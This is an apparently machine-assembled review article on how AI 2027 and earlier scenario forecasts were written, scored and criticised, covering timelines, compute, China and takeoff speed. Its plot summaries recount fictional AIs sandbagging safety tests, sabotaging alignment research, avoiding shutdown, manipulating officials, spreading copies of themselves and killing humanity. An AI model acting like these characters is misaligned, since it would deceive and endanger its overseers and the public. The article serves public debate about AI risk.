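# How skeptics and AI ethics scholars received AI 2027 and similar scenario forecasts

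## What AI 2027 says and how it was written

*AI 2027* is a story about the near future of artificial intelligence by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors, which they offered as a scenario forecast, a detailed account of one possible future that represents their best guess at how events could go. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it online on April 3, 2025, as its first major release. The story proceeds month by month through 2027 and more loosely after that. It begins with clumsy AI assistants in mid-2025 and reaches superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, in December 2027. It has two alternative endings, one in which an AI kills almost everyone in 2030 and another in which humans stay in control, but with that control held by only a handful of people. According to Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth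 Cox, millions of people had read it by 2026, including the US vice president, JD Vance.

### The story up to the vote

AI 2027 invents a company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and places its rivals three to nine months behind it. In late 2025, OpenBrain is building the world's largest datacenters and prioritizing AI that can speed up AI research. By automating its research, it aims to pull ahead of its American rivals and China, whose leading company is called DeepCent in the scenario.

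The first product of this strategy, Agent-1, makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster by early 2026. AI 2027 expresses this as an "AI R&D progress multiplier" of 1.5, meaning that the company makes as much algorithmic progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. Algorithmic progress here means better training methods, which AI 2027 assumes account for about half of all AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which grows at its usual pace even as AI speeds up the research. So when the multiplier reaches 10 in June 2027, overall AI progress is only about five times faster than before.

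China, with about 12% of the world's AI-relevant computing power, begins to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress and might be able to survive and copy itself if it got out. The company keeps it in-house. A month later Chinese spies steal its weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model and lets whoever holds it run the model. AI 2027 describes the theft in some detail. The spies use an insider's credentials, take about 4% of the file from each of about 25 servers, and finish in under two hours. American cyberattacks in retaliation do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

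Two research breakthroughs in March 2027 lead to Agent-3. One lets the model reason in long strings of numbers ("neuralese") instead of written English. These carry perhaps a thousand times more information, but people cannot read them. The other is a training loop in which OpenBrain uses a lot of computing power to get better answers from a model, trains a new model to reach those answers with less, and repeats the process. Agent-3 codes better than any human, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. Algorithmic progress becomes only four times faster, though, because experiments still need computing power and extra coding labor brings diminishing returns. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human, and 300,000 copies of it make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. This is the story's intelligence explosion, in which progress accelerates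 because AI does the research that improves AI.

In AI 2027, the trouble comes from how OpenBrain trains its models. The company's Spec sets out how they should behave, but OpenBrain can't check whether a model has absorbed it. Training rewards success at hard tasks, and it rewards honesty only where a grader can tell honest answers from answers that just look honest. Agent-4 ends up with drives to do research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down, and with almost no concern for people. AI researchers call this misalignment. Agent-4 begins quietly sabotaging the research that might expose it. One clue is that Agent-4 does better on some safety tasks when Agent-3 adds random noise to it, as though it had been putting effort into doing them badly.

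In AI 2027, the evidence against Agent-4 falls short of proof. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times in October 2027, the public is furious, and the White House sets up a joint Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders. The committee has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with DeepCent two months behind.

### The race ending and the slowdown ending

In the race ending, the oversight committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Quick retraining removes the warning signs but not their cause. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 wins officials' trust through ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, done extremely well. AI 2027 notes that the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at this as a typical corporate lobbyist. Through 2028 the United States and China build robot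 factories under AI management, each afraid of the other's. In 2029 the two countries' AIs broker a peace under which a jointly designed system, Consensus-1, replaces them both. Its real loyalty is to the two misaligned AIs it replaced. In mid-2030, when people have become an obstacle to its expansion, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors.

The slowdown ending starts from the same meeting, but the 6–4 vote goes the other way. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which copies of Agent-4 coordinate, questions the copies separately, catches them in contradictory lies and shuts the model down. Dozens of outside safety researchers join the project. They build Safer-1, which has to reason in readable English and is less capable as a result. It can speed up research barely 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still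 misaligned, but anyone who reads its reasoning can see it plotting. Studying it leads to a trustworthy successor and, by April 2028, to a superintelligent one, Safer-4. Meanwhile, the president has used emergency powers to merge the trailing American companies into OpenBrain. Safer-4 strikes a bargain with its Chinese counterpart, which is misaligned and betrays its own government, and in 2030 an AI-assisted coup brings elections to China. Humanity expands into space under a world government that Washington plainly runs. AI 2027 leaves open whether the Oversight Committee ever gives up its control of the AIs.

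AI 2027 has two endings, which is unusual for a forecast. Lifland explained the choice in August 2026 in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, episode 50 of the podcast AXRP. The team wanted to ask what success would look like, and feared that a single ending would make them seem more confident than they were. They also tried for some time to write a good ending in which making AI safe required a delay of more than two or three months, but could not make the geopolitics believable. The hopeful ending therefore depends on the technical problem being fairly easy, and AI 2027 acknowledges in an appendix that its technical assumptions are optimistic.

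### The milestones, and what "2027" meant

The authors mark the climb in 2027 with four milestones, which they date as follows in the race ending.

| Milestone | Definition | Date in the story |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder (SC) | AI that does the coding work of the best engineers, faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher (SAR) | The same, for all the cognitive work of AI research | August 2027 |
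| Superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR) | AI vastly better at AI research than the best human researcher | November 2027 |
| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task | December 2027 |

Forecasters call the transition from the first row to the last "takeoff", and in AI 2027 it takes nine months. The authors described the pace of 2027 as roughly their median guess and thought it could plausibly be about five times slower or faster, so a year's events could take anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

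The team's later work adds two milestones. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts an automated coder (AC), the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The team also defined top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and uses it as a working definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The later work also defines SAR more sharply, as the point at which a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the world's best human researchers working without AI.

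The difference between a forecast's modal year and its median year helps explain the 2027 in AI 2027's title. The modal year is the single most likely one, while the median is the year by which a milestone is as likely as not to have happened. For example, a forecaster might give a milestone a 5% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, with the other 38% spread thinly over later years and "never". The modal year is then 2027, but the median is 2029, because the chances add up to 40% by the end of 2028 and 52% by the end of 2029. This forecaster can honestly call 2027 the most likely year while thinking there is an 80% chance that the milestone won't arrive that year.

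When work on AI 2027 began, 2027 was Kokotajlo's median for AGI. Two months before publication he moved it to 2028, and Lifland's was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026). They kept the story's 2027 date because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction and, as Alexander admitted in his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested that readers think of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which would mean roughly a one in five chance that events move at least that fast.

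That nuance was often lost, and the team is partly to blame. In the week of publication, Kokotajlo told Kevin Roose of the New York Times, in a column that The Star reprinted as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025), that the team predicted AI would be better than humans at everything "by the end of 2027 or so". On November 22, 2025, the team added a note to the website's foreword saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 was their modal year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". Their dates have since moved later and then earlier again.

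### Who wrote it, and how

Kokotajlo, who leads the project, worked on governance at OpenAI until 2024, when he left because he considered the company reckless. Lifland is a forecaster who ranks first on the RAND Forecasting Initiative's all-time leaderboard. Thomas Larsen founded the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization, and Romeo Dean, a computer science student at Harvard, handled the compute and security forecasts. These four wrote the content. Alexander, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, joined as a part-time volunteer in October 2024 and rewrote several drafts, including the last, to make them engaging. AI 2027 credits him with the fun parts and the other four with the boring ones. Lifland told AXRP that Alexander spent far less time on the project than anyone else but probably contributed a great deal to its success.

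Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. The authors kept asking what would happen next, writing the period up to mid-2025, then the one after it, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they threw the result away and started over. They say they were not aiming for any particular conclusion and wrote the race ending first. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. AI Futures Project's *About Us* page thanks reviewers including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and Gary Marcus, a well-known skeptic of the current approach to AI. The exercises are four-hour simulations for eight to fourteen players, and they start in April 2027 of the story. The authors chose that date because it is the last point that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". Everything about the committee, the superintelligences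 and the year 2030 comes after it.

Lifland says the team tried to choose what they thought most likely on large matters, such as misalignment and the government's involvement, and then filled in details they knew to be improbable. They gave the particular goals that Agent-4 acquires perhaps a 10% or 20% chance. They also could not simply write down the most likely event for each month, because such a story would never include a shock with a 3% monthly chance, even though that shock has a better than even chance of happening within two years.

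### The five supplements

AI 2027's *Research* page has five papers that accompany the story. The compute forecast estimates how many chips the leading companies will have and how many AI researchers they can run on them. The timelines forecast estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, based partly on the growing length of the tasks that AI can complete. The takeoff forecast estimates how long it will then take to reach superintelligence. The security forecast argues that theft of a leading model is plausible, and the AI goals forecast surveys the goals such systems might pursue.

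In another Astral Codex Ten post, *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander credited these papers with turning the scenario from a "cool story" into a research-backed contribution to debate. But the team mostly did not build models first and then write a story to match. As Lifland described it, the compute numbers went more or less straight into the scenario, and the work on AI goals determined what Agent-4 would pursue. The timelines and takeoff papers came later, when shifting the plot by a year or two would have required extensive rewriting. The takeoff work influenced the spacing of the milestones, but otherwise the two papers were mainly "an explanation of our reasoning". The choice of year came from Kokotajlo's earlier judgment that AI was already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies mainly needed to train it for those.

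A flaw in the timelines model does not refute AI 2027's date, because the date did not come from the model. But without the model, the date rests on the informed intuition of a few people. The modeling changed the authors' beliefs more than it changed what they wrote. Early versions moved Lifland's median for AGI earlier, to 2032, and helped move Kokotajlo's later, to 2028.

### Stated aims and three readings

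The authors write on the website that their "goal is predictive accuracy" and that the text is "not a recommendation or exhortation". They disown many of the choices that characters make on both branches, but they say outright that voting to slow down is better than voting to race. Lifland also told AXRP that the team hoped to reach a wide audience, and that a scenario feels more pressing and real to people than an abstract argument does. The team published its policy proposal 15 months after AI 2027, in a second scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*. Its centerpiece is a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

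Some readers have treated *AI 2027* as a forecast, with dates and numbers to check against events. Its authors invite this, and offer $100 to anyone who finds an error and $2,500 for a high-quality rival scenario. Ali Farhadi, chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, judged it as a forecast in Roose's column and found no grounding in scientific evidence.

Others have read AI 2027 as advocacy in the form of fiction. Roose called it "rigorously researched science fiction". He thought the exercise was worth doing, but he expected critics to say that such stories are better at frightening people than educating them. He also worried that a dramatic plot would draw attention away from duller futures in which AI mostly behaves well.

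AI 2027 anticipates the charge of hype. The foreword to its PDF edition grants that it is tempting to dismiss talk of imminent superintelligence as "just hype", and disclaims any desire to hype AI. But the foreword opens by citing the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all predicted AGI within five years. Readers who regard those predictions as marketing are likely to regard the scenario the same way.

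## Earlier scenarios and their reception, 2021 to March 2025

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Kokotajlo posted a similar scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, on the forum LessWrong. He was then working at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He built each year on the one before, as he and his co-authors later did in AI 2027, and stopped at 2026. He wanted to avoid choosing an ending and arranging the story to reach it, as he argued most authors do. He said he knew of no equally detailed story that struck him as clearly more plausible, but that he had made up a lot of his own and expected the real world to depart from it quickly. He added that anyone who wanted to hold that against him should first show a scenario of their own from 2021 that was as detailed and more accurate.

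### What the 2021 story got right and wrong

In *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025), Jonny Spicer scored the predictions for 2022 to 2024. Collier went over the whole story with Kokotajlo in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026). The table lists some of the clearer hits and misses.

| Prediction | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI products earn back the cost of training within about a year | 2023 | Right |
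| The US and China fight over chips, with export controls | 2024 | Right, but the controls came in late 2022 |
| Chatbot growth slows and the hype fades | 2024 | Wrong |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | Wrong; the shortage got worse |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts | 2025 | Happened in late 2022 |
| Developers care less about making models bigger and more about letting them run longer before answering | 2025 | Right |
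| Safety researchers tempt AIs to misbehave and get confusing results | 2025 | Right |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Right |
| AI propaganda and censorship divide the internet into separate political territories | 2026 | Mostly wrong |

Some of Kokotajlo's predictions came true in a different way than he had imagined. He thought developers would get capable agents by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He has conceded that he was wrong about propaganda, although he told Collier that nobody outside the platforms knows how large its effect is. On Second Thoughts he had to point out that this concession was about the 2021 story, not AI 2027.

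Collier suggested that the missed prediction about chip factories was one example of a wider mistake, that people who expect fast AI progress underestimate how long things take in the physical world. Kokotajlo disagreed. He had predicted hundreds of millions of regular chatbot users by 2026 and the real number was in the billions, so if anything he had been too cautious about adoption. But software adoption doesn't address Collier's question about the physical world, and one missed prediction about factories is too little evidence to settle it. The question matters for AI 2027, in which robot factories spread across two countries within a couple of years.

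Spicer found 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 of them right, 9 ambiguous or partly right, and 7 wrong. (These are the sums of his yearly counts; his own totals contain an addition error.) Accuracy fell for later years, from 7 of 9 right for 2022 to 7 of 16 for 2024, and the technical predictions were more accurate than the ones about society. Spicer spent about an hour on the exercise, relied mostly on intuition, and counted vague statements such as "the hype is building" as predictions. He also changed several scores after hearing from Lifland, who was then working on AI 2027, though Lifland did not review all the scores.

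### The record as a credential

This record became part of the case for taking AI 2027 seriously. Alexander opened his introduction to it on Astral Codex Ten with the 2021 story and the line "He got it all right", before listing the exceptions. The scenario's summary, which Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, includes "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario. People have since bet on how the two scenarios will compare.

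Collier asked Kokotajlo how much the 2021 story's record should count, and he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." AI 2027 looks fewer years ahead, which should make it easier to get right, but it includes more technological changes. The 2021 story goes from models that predict text to chatbots, then to models that reason in writing, then to agents. AI 2027 adds large organizations of agents, models that keep learning, new architectures and an intelligence explosion. Little in the 2021 story depends on AI improving AI, so its success is better evidence for the first part of AI 2027 than for anything after March 2027.

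Kokotajlo had meant to continue the 2021 story. In a note added after ChatGPT's release, he explained that his median for AGI had been about 2029 when he wrote it, and that his unfinished draft for 2027 ended in an AI takeover. He had stopped because takeover was difficult to write about. He suspected that many readers who thought AGI was decades away had found the story reasonable without noticing where it was heading. One commenter answered that a Dyson swarm, a vast array of solar collectors around the sun, was nearly impossible within eight years. Kokotajlo asked for disagreements about the period up to 2026, and the argument went on to nanobots and the dismantling of Mercury.

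AI forecasting has no long record of tested forecasts, so a single story that one person scored in an hour carries more weight than it would in a field that had one. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

### *Situational Awareness*: counting orders of magnitude

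The best-known predecessor of AI 2027, Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, is an argument rather than a story. It came out in June 2024 as a 165-page series of essays, and researchers later used an excerpt from it in an experiment on AI experts. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. OpenAI fired him in April 2024. According to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, he says this was because he had asked outside experts for feedback on a safety document, which the company regarded as a leak. He launched an investment fund for AGI alongside the essays.

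The first essay, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, measures progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or slightly more than threefold. Algorithms were improving at about the same rate, so each year a given result needed roughly a third of the computing power it had needed the year before. Together, the two trends make "effective compute" grow about tenfold a year. At that rate, the growth over the nearly five years from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to the end of 2027 is consistent with Aschenbrenner's estimate of a 100,000-fold increase. He estimates that the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was about as large.

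He then adds "unhobbling", which means removing limits that can keep a model from using abilities it already has, such as having no tools or having to answer without working through the problem first. This would turn chatbots into agents that can do the work of a remote employee.

The last step converts compute into ability. Aschenbrenner likens GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high schooler, and infers that another jump of the same size could produce a model that can do an AI researcher's work, which he calls "strikingly plausible" by 2027. In his scenario, automated research then leads quickly to superintelligence, and the first country to get there gains a decisive military and economic advantage.

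### Objections to the trend lines

Trent Kannegieter objected to that last conversion in *AI Timelines and National Security* (2024), an article for the national security publication Lawfare. GPT-4 did better than most high schoolers on exams but could not be trusted with many jobs a high schooler can do. If "smart high schooler" is the wrong description of GPT-4, then even a steady trend in compute does not show what another 100,000-fold increase would bring.

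Kannegieter also argued that language models cannot reason. He borrowed a phrase from the linguist Emily Bender, a prominent critic of such models, who says that people who see understanding in fluent text "conflate word form and meaning". His evidence included GPT-4's failures at five-digit arithmetic and a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. These examples are now out of date. By June 2026, leading models scored about 80% on SWE-Bench Pro, a demanding test of software engineering, according to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026).

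Kannegieter's objection about data was harder to dismiss in 2024. Aschenbrenner had conceded that developers were running out of internet text and that progress would level off without something new. Meta's Llama 3 had already trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and repeating the same text helps less and less. Aschenbrenner answered that people inside the companies were optimistic, and that more efficient ways to learn must exist because a person learns far more from a dense textbook than a model does by skimming it once. Kannegieter replied that Aschenbrenner was relying on faith that somebody would find a solution.

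In the same month as the essays, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, that there was "virtually no chance that scaling alone will lead to AGI". They thought that people had misunderstood the research on scaling, and they saw commercial pressure toward smaller models. But Aschenbrenner wasn't relying on scaling alone. He attributed about half of the growth in effective compute to better algorithms, and he expected further gains from unhobbling. So the disagreement is about whether new methods will keep arriving on schedule. Aschenbrenner thought they would because they always had, and he advised readers never to bet against deep learning. One method he expected was giving models more computing power while they work out an answer, as Dubach notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*.

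### The race with China and the investment fund

Kannegieter worried that if the forecast convinced officials that a contest for survival would be over in three years, they could justify almost anything. He compared this with the red scares and the domino theory of the Cold War. Another ten years would leave time for safety research and for building trust between governments. His objection holds even if Aschenbrenner is right about the technology, as long as he is wrong about the date.

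Others rejected the strategy of racing to superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which cites Aschenbrenner for the idea of an American-led project modeled on the Manhattan Project, argues that such a race is self-defeating.

Whether China is racing at all is also in question. Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, concluded that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence comes almost entirely from people and organizations associated with the United States, in a passage quoted by *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). A similar passage in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) holds that the real race is between companies, most of them American. Yet the same work includes reporters' recollections that President Biden's senior officials talked privately about little except beating China. Aschenbrenner may therefore have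 been right about how US officials would think, even if he was wrong about China. The belief in a Chinese race could also become true, since a Chinese government that constantly hears about an American race may decide it has to join.

"Virtually nobody is pricing in what's coming in AI", Aschenbrenner wrote when he announced the essays, and his fund stood to profit if he was right. Kannegieter thought this incentive called for intense scrutiny. The AI Now Institute, a research organization critical of the AI industry, argues more generally that companies use the promise of AGI as a sales pitch to investors. A fund that bets on fast progress loses money if progress is slow, so the stake is some evidence that Aschenbrenner meant what he wrote. But the fund can also gain when other investors adopt his view, whether or not the view is correct. His motives are a good reason to check his numbers,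 which people were able to do by 2026.

### How the numbers stood in 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts of inputs have held up well. The *Two-Year Scorecard*, from June 2026, rates the growth of effective compute as on track, based on an audit by Nathan Delisle that found individual models scattered within about half an order of magnitude of the trend. Investment has exceeded the forecast, but revenue has fallen short. Aschenbrenner sketched an annual rate of about $100 billion, and the most generous estimate in March 2026 was $60 billion. The scorecard's verdicts are best treated as one informed reading, because its author runs a website that tracks these predictions and drafted the post with a lot of help from the AI model Claude.

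Aschenbrenner's clearest miss was his forecast for open models, which anyone can download. He expected them to fade as American companies kept their best methods secret, and much of his case for strict security at the laboratories depended on this. The scorecard puts the best Chinese open models three to six months behind the frontier. If a rival can download something nearly as good a few months later, secrecy provides only a brief lead. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that the gap is still wide enough to make a race urgent.

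Dubach likewise finds Aschenbrenner more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, where he expected a security clampdown but commercial deals and looser export controls followed instead. Spicer had noticed much the same thing about Kokotajlo's 2021 story. In June 2026, with 18 months to go, the scorecard still listed Aschenbrenner's central claim, that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, as "open". By November the AI 2027 team was forecasting superhuman AI researchers for 2027.

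### Clymer's worst case

In February 2025, two months before AI 2027, Joshua Clymer of the AI safety organization Redwood Research published a short story, *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years*. Its AI, U3, becomes superintelligent, secretly takes control of its creators' computers, sabotages their safety measures and spreads copies of itself to rival countries. It uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers, then releases engineered pathogens. With help from human collaborators and hidden industrial bases, it outgrows what is left of the world's governments. It keeps the few surviving humans in managed enclosures.

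Much of this resembles the race ending of AI 2027, but Clymer claimed less for his story. He told readers at the start that it was not a prediction and that he did not expect progress to be so fast. He described it as his worst nightmare, plausible enough to worry about. To refute such a story, a reader would have to show that some step in it could not happen, because pointing to a missed date would not be enough. AI 2027 presented a similar plot as its authors' best guess, so they also had to defend how likely it was.

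The podcast Cognitive Revolution broadcast an AI-narrated version of Clymer's story. It called the story "fictional yet plausible", which is close to how Clymer described it, but gave the episode a less careful title, *Blueprint for AI Armageddon*.

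## Objections to the plot and the authors' replies, April to July 2025

Kokotajlo and colleagues reported in a roundup of reactions that almost a million people visited AI 2027's website in its first few weeks, and 166,000 watched Kokotajlo and Alexander discuss it with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Kokotajlo also appeared on the New York Times podcast Hard Fork and with the conservative host Glenn Beck, and team members gave talks at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. Rodriguez puts the number of readers in the first few weeks at over a million. That is probably too high, since not everyone who opens a page that long reads it.

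Vice President Vance appears to have read AI 2027. On May 15, 2025, the New York Times published Ross Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, a conversation with Kokotajlo. Six days later, in Douthat's *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Vance said he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". It does not seem to have changed his mind about the economy, since he expected AI to make workers more productive rather than replace them. He did describe the same dilemma that the Oversight Committee faces in the scenario. When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

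The team invited skeptics to bet against it and had confirmed two bets by the time of the roundup. Diego Basch bet $100 that AI would not reach the superhuman coder milestone by the end of 2028. Jan Kulveit bet that AI 2027 would prove less accurate than Kokotajlo's 2021 story. He pays $800 in April 2028 if he is wrong and receives $100 if he is right, so the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 89% sure that he is right. The team member who wrote up the bet thought that even at these odds the team was giving Kulveit money.

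Most of the other offers were about whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028. The written criticism was more varied. Peter Johnson criticized the growth curve in the timelines forecast, but several other critics accepted fast progress, at least for the sake of argument, and disputed how the companies, governments and AIs behave in the story.

### One leader, China and the public

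The AI safety researcher Max Harms mostly liked AI 2027, but he doubted that one American company would pull ahead as OpenBrain does, and expected several to race close together. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that most industries have a technological leader, even if its lead is only a few months, and that an intelligence explosion would turn those months into a large gap in ability. Their reply holds if the explosion is as fast as they think. At the tenfold multiplier that OpenBrain reaches in June 2027, three months of algorithmic research produce as much progress as two and a half years at the old pace. If takeoff lasts several years instead, competitors have time to copy the leader. Companies already copy each other constantly by reading each other's papers and hiring each other's researchers, according to AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. Harms's objection is therefore hard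 to judge without an estimate of how fast takeoff will be.

Harms also doubted that China would clearly fall behind or "wake up" to the need to catch up. Philip, host of the YouTube channel AI Explained, thought the authors underrated China's chance of matching or overtaking the United States. Many readers agreed, and the team replied with *Why America Wins*.

The authors' reply was mostly about chips. They estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and they expected these shares to hold through 2027. But American chips are spread over many companies, and the race depends on how many a single project can use. In the story, China puts 10% of the world's total into one national project, while the leading American company has 15–20%. The American advantage therefore shrinks from fivefold to at most twofold, so China stays only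 three to six months behind. The authors granted that China would be in a strong position if the intelligence explosion came in the 2030s, when the country could make more of its own chips.

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives some support to both sides. American companies spend only a fraction of their computing power on training frontier models, so China can build competitive ones with less. China's shortage of computing power limits it more in running models widely and trying many approaches. This helps the authors' case, because in AI 2027 the country that can run the most AI researchers and experiments wins. In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander later put the American advantage in computing power at tenfold. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) ranked access to chips as the most important ingredient in developing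 AI, though Anthropic is an American developer with a stake in the answer.

Harms's doubt about China waking up looks stronger. In the story, Beijing starts to nationalize its AI research in mid-2026, but Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers were not aiming for AGI (*Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, 2026).

Harms and Philip objected to the scenario's account of public opinion for opposite reasons. Harms thought the public would not take AI seriously even after seeing very advanced models, and that AI companies would be more popular than the story suggests. Philip thought the authors underestimated the anger that AIs capable of hacking on their own would cause. The authors answered Harms that OpenAI's net approval already stood at −24 and would fall further as people lost jobs. They answered Philip by defending their prediction that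 only 4% of Americans will name AI as the country's most important problem in Gallup's 2027 poll. They argued that climate change had just scored 1% and that the most frightening abilities would stay secret. This is a reasonable defense of the number, but people can be very angry about something without ranking it above the economy, so the poll would not show whether Philip was right.

Harms also questioned whether the Trump administration would follow a sane and predictable AI policy. The authors cited its recent move to stop China from buying Nvidia's H20 chips. One decision is weak evidence, and export controls later loosened, as Dubach found when he checked Aschenbrenner's predictions. The authors did not directly answer Harms's suggestion that companies would release models as strong as Agent-3 rather than keep them in-house. They needed to, because their reply to another critic, Anton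 Leicht, depends on the models staying in-house.

### Tariffs, investors and slow adoption

Leicht argued that AI progress is "homeostatic", meaning that it slows itself down as AI becomes more important. In his account, nimble startups turn into corporate service providers, serving customers uses computing power that could have gone into research, and the public pushes back. Narayanan and Kapoor also expected slow adoption, for somewhat different reasons.

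Kokotajlo and colleagues agreed that these effects were real, but said that most of the progress in their scenario happens in private, before AI spreads much further through society. Leicht had expected this answer. He thought investors and governments were gambling on predictions about AI and would need to see successful products before they invested the much larger sums that superintelligence would require. The authors replied that the intelligence explosion would take only about a year, and that private demonstrations could keep investors paying for that long. They cited the startup Safe Superintelligence, which had reached a valuation of $30 billion without making a product.

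A valuation is not the same as money spent on datacenters, and the reply works only if takeoff is short. The authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly take five times as long, and five years is a long time for companies to raise money on demonstrations. Still, the evidence from 2026 favors the authors so far. In the June 2026 scorecard of Aschenbrenner's predictions, investment had exceeded his forecast even though revenue had fallen short.

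Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, worried about President Trump's tariffs. He estimated, component by component, that they could raise the total cost of an AI datacenter by 15–17% or more. The authors accepted the figure but replied that the computing power behind the largest AI models grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% difference amounts to about six weeks of growth. They allowed for a delay of a few months.

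This is a good answer to a one-time rise in costs, but a recession could slow the growth itself, and the authors said only that economic trouble would "probably" take a constant percentage off. The writer Yitzi published an alternative scenario in which a stock market crash, a conflict over Taiwan and public protest together delay the intelligence explosion into the next decade. The authors said this could happen. If three such shocks are independent and each has a 30% chance, there is a 66% chance of at least one. The authors cited such shocks as part of the reason their median dates were later than their modal ones.

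### Benchmarks and real work

Philip mainly objected that AI would master tests well before it could do jobs. He expected it to beat people on all public benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 but still have weaknesses that specialists had to cover. Lifland replied that the timelines forecast already included an estimate of this gap. Philip had read the forecast and thought it ignored two of his four concerns and assumed away a third, that something outside AI could interrupt funding or the supply of computing power.

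One of Philip's concerns was knowledge that never reaches the internet. Top researchers and specialist companies hold much of it, know what it is worth, and would ration it. He was also concerned about reliability. The forecast used an 80% success rate as one of its thresholds, which he considered shockingly low for anything that runs without supervision. An AI that succeeds at 80% of its tasks completes ten in a row only about 11% of the time, if its failures are independent and nobody catches them. At 99%, the figure is about 90%. The 11% figure illustrates his concern but is too pessimistic, because real systems can check their work and try again.

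Lifland's reply shows that the team allowed for a gap, but not that it allowed for a large enough one. In June 2026, the Aschenbrenner scorecard reported high scores on software engineering tests, but these can't settle whether the allowance was large enough, because both men expected high scores.

### Newman's argument from Amdahl's law

The software engineer Steve Newman made the most thorough objection to the story's speed in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He called the authors' work the best-researched argument for short timelines, but criticized the calculation behind the takeoff. The authors had first estimated how long human researchers would need for each step without help from AI or growth in computing power, and then how much AI would speed up the work.

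| Step | Humans alone | Speed-up from AI, start to end of step | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5× to 25× | 2 to 8 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25× to 250× | 1 to 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250× to 2,000× | 17 days to 5 months |

The last column divides the time each step would take humans by the highest and lowest speed-ups for that step. Together the steps would take humans about 117 years, but only 3 to 22 months with AI. (Newman warned that adding medians like this is sloppy statistics.) The plot of 2027 therefore depends heavily on the speed-ups.

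Amdahl's law comes from computer engineering, where it limits how much faster a program can run when only part of it benefits from extra processors. If a share *u* of the original work stays at its old speed and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / (u + (1 − u)/k)

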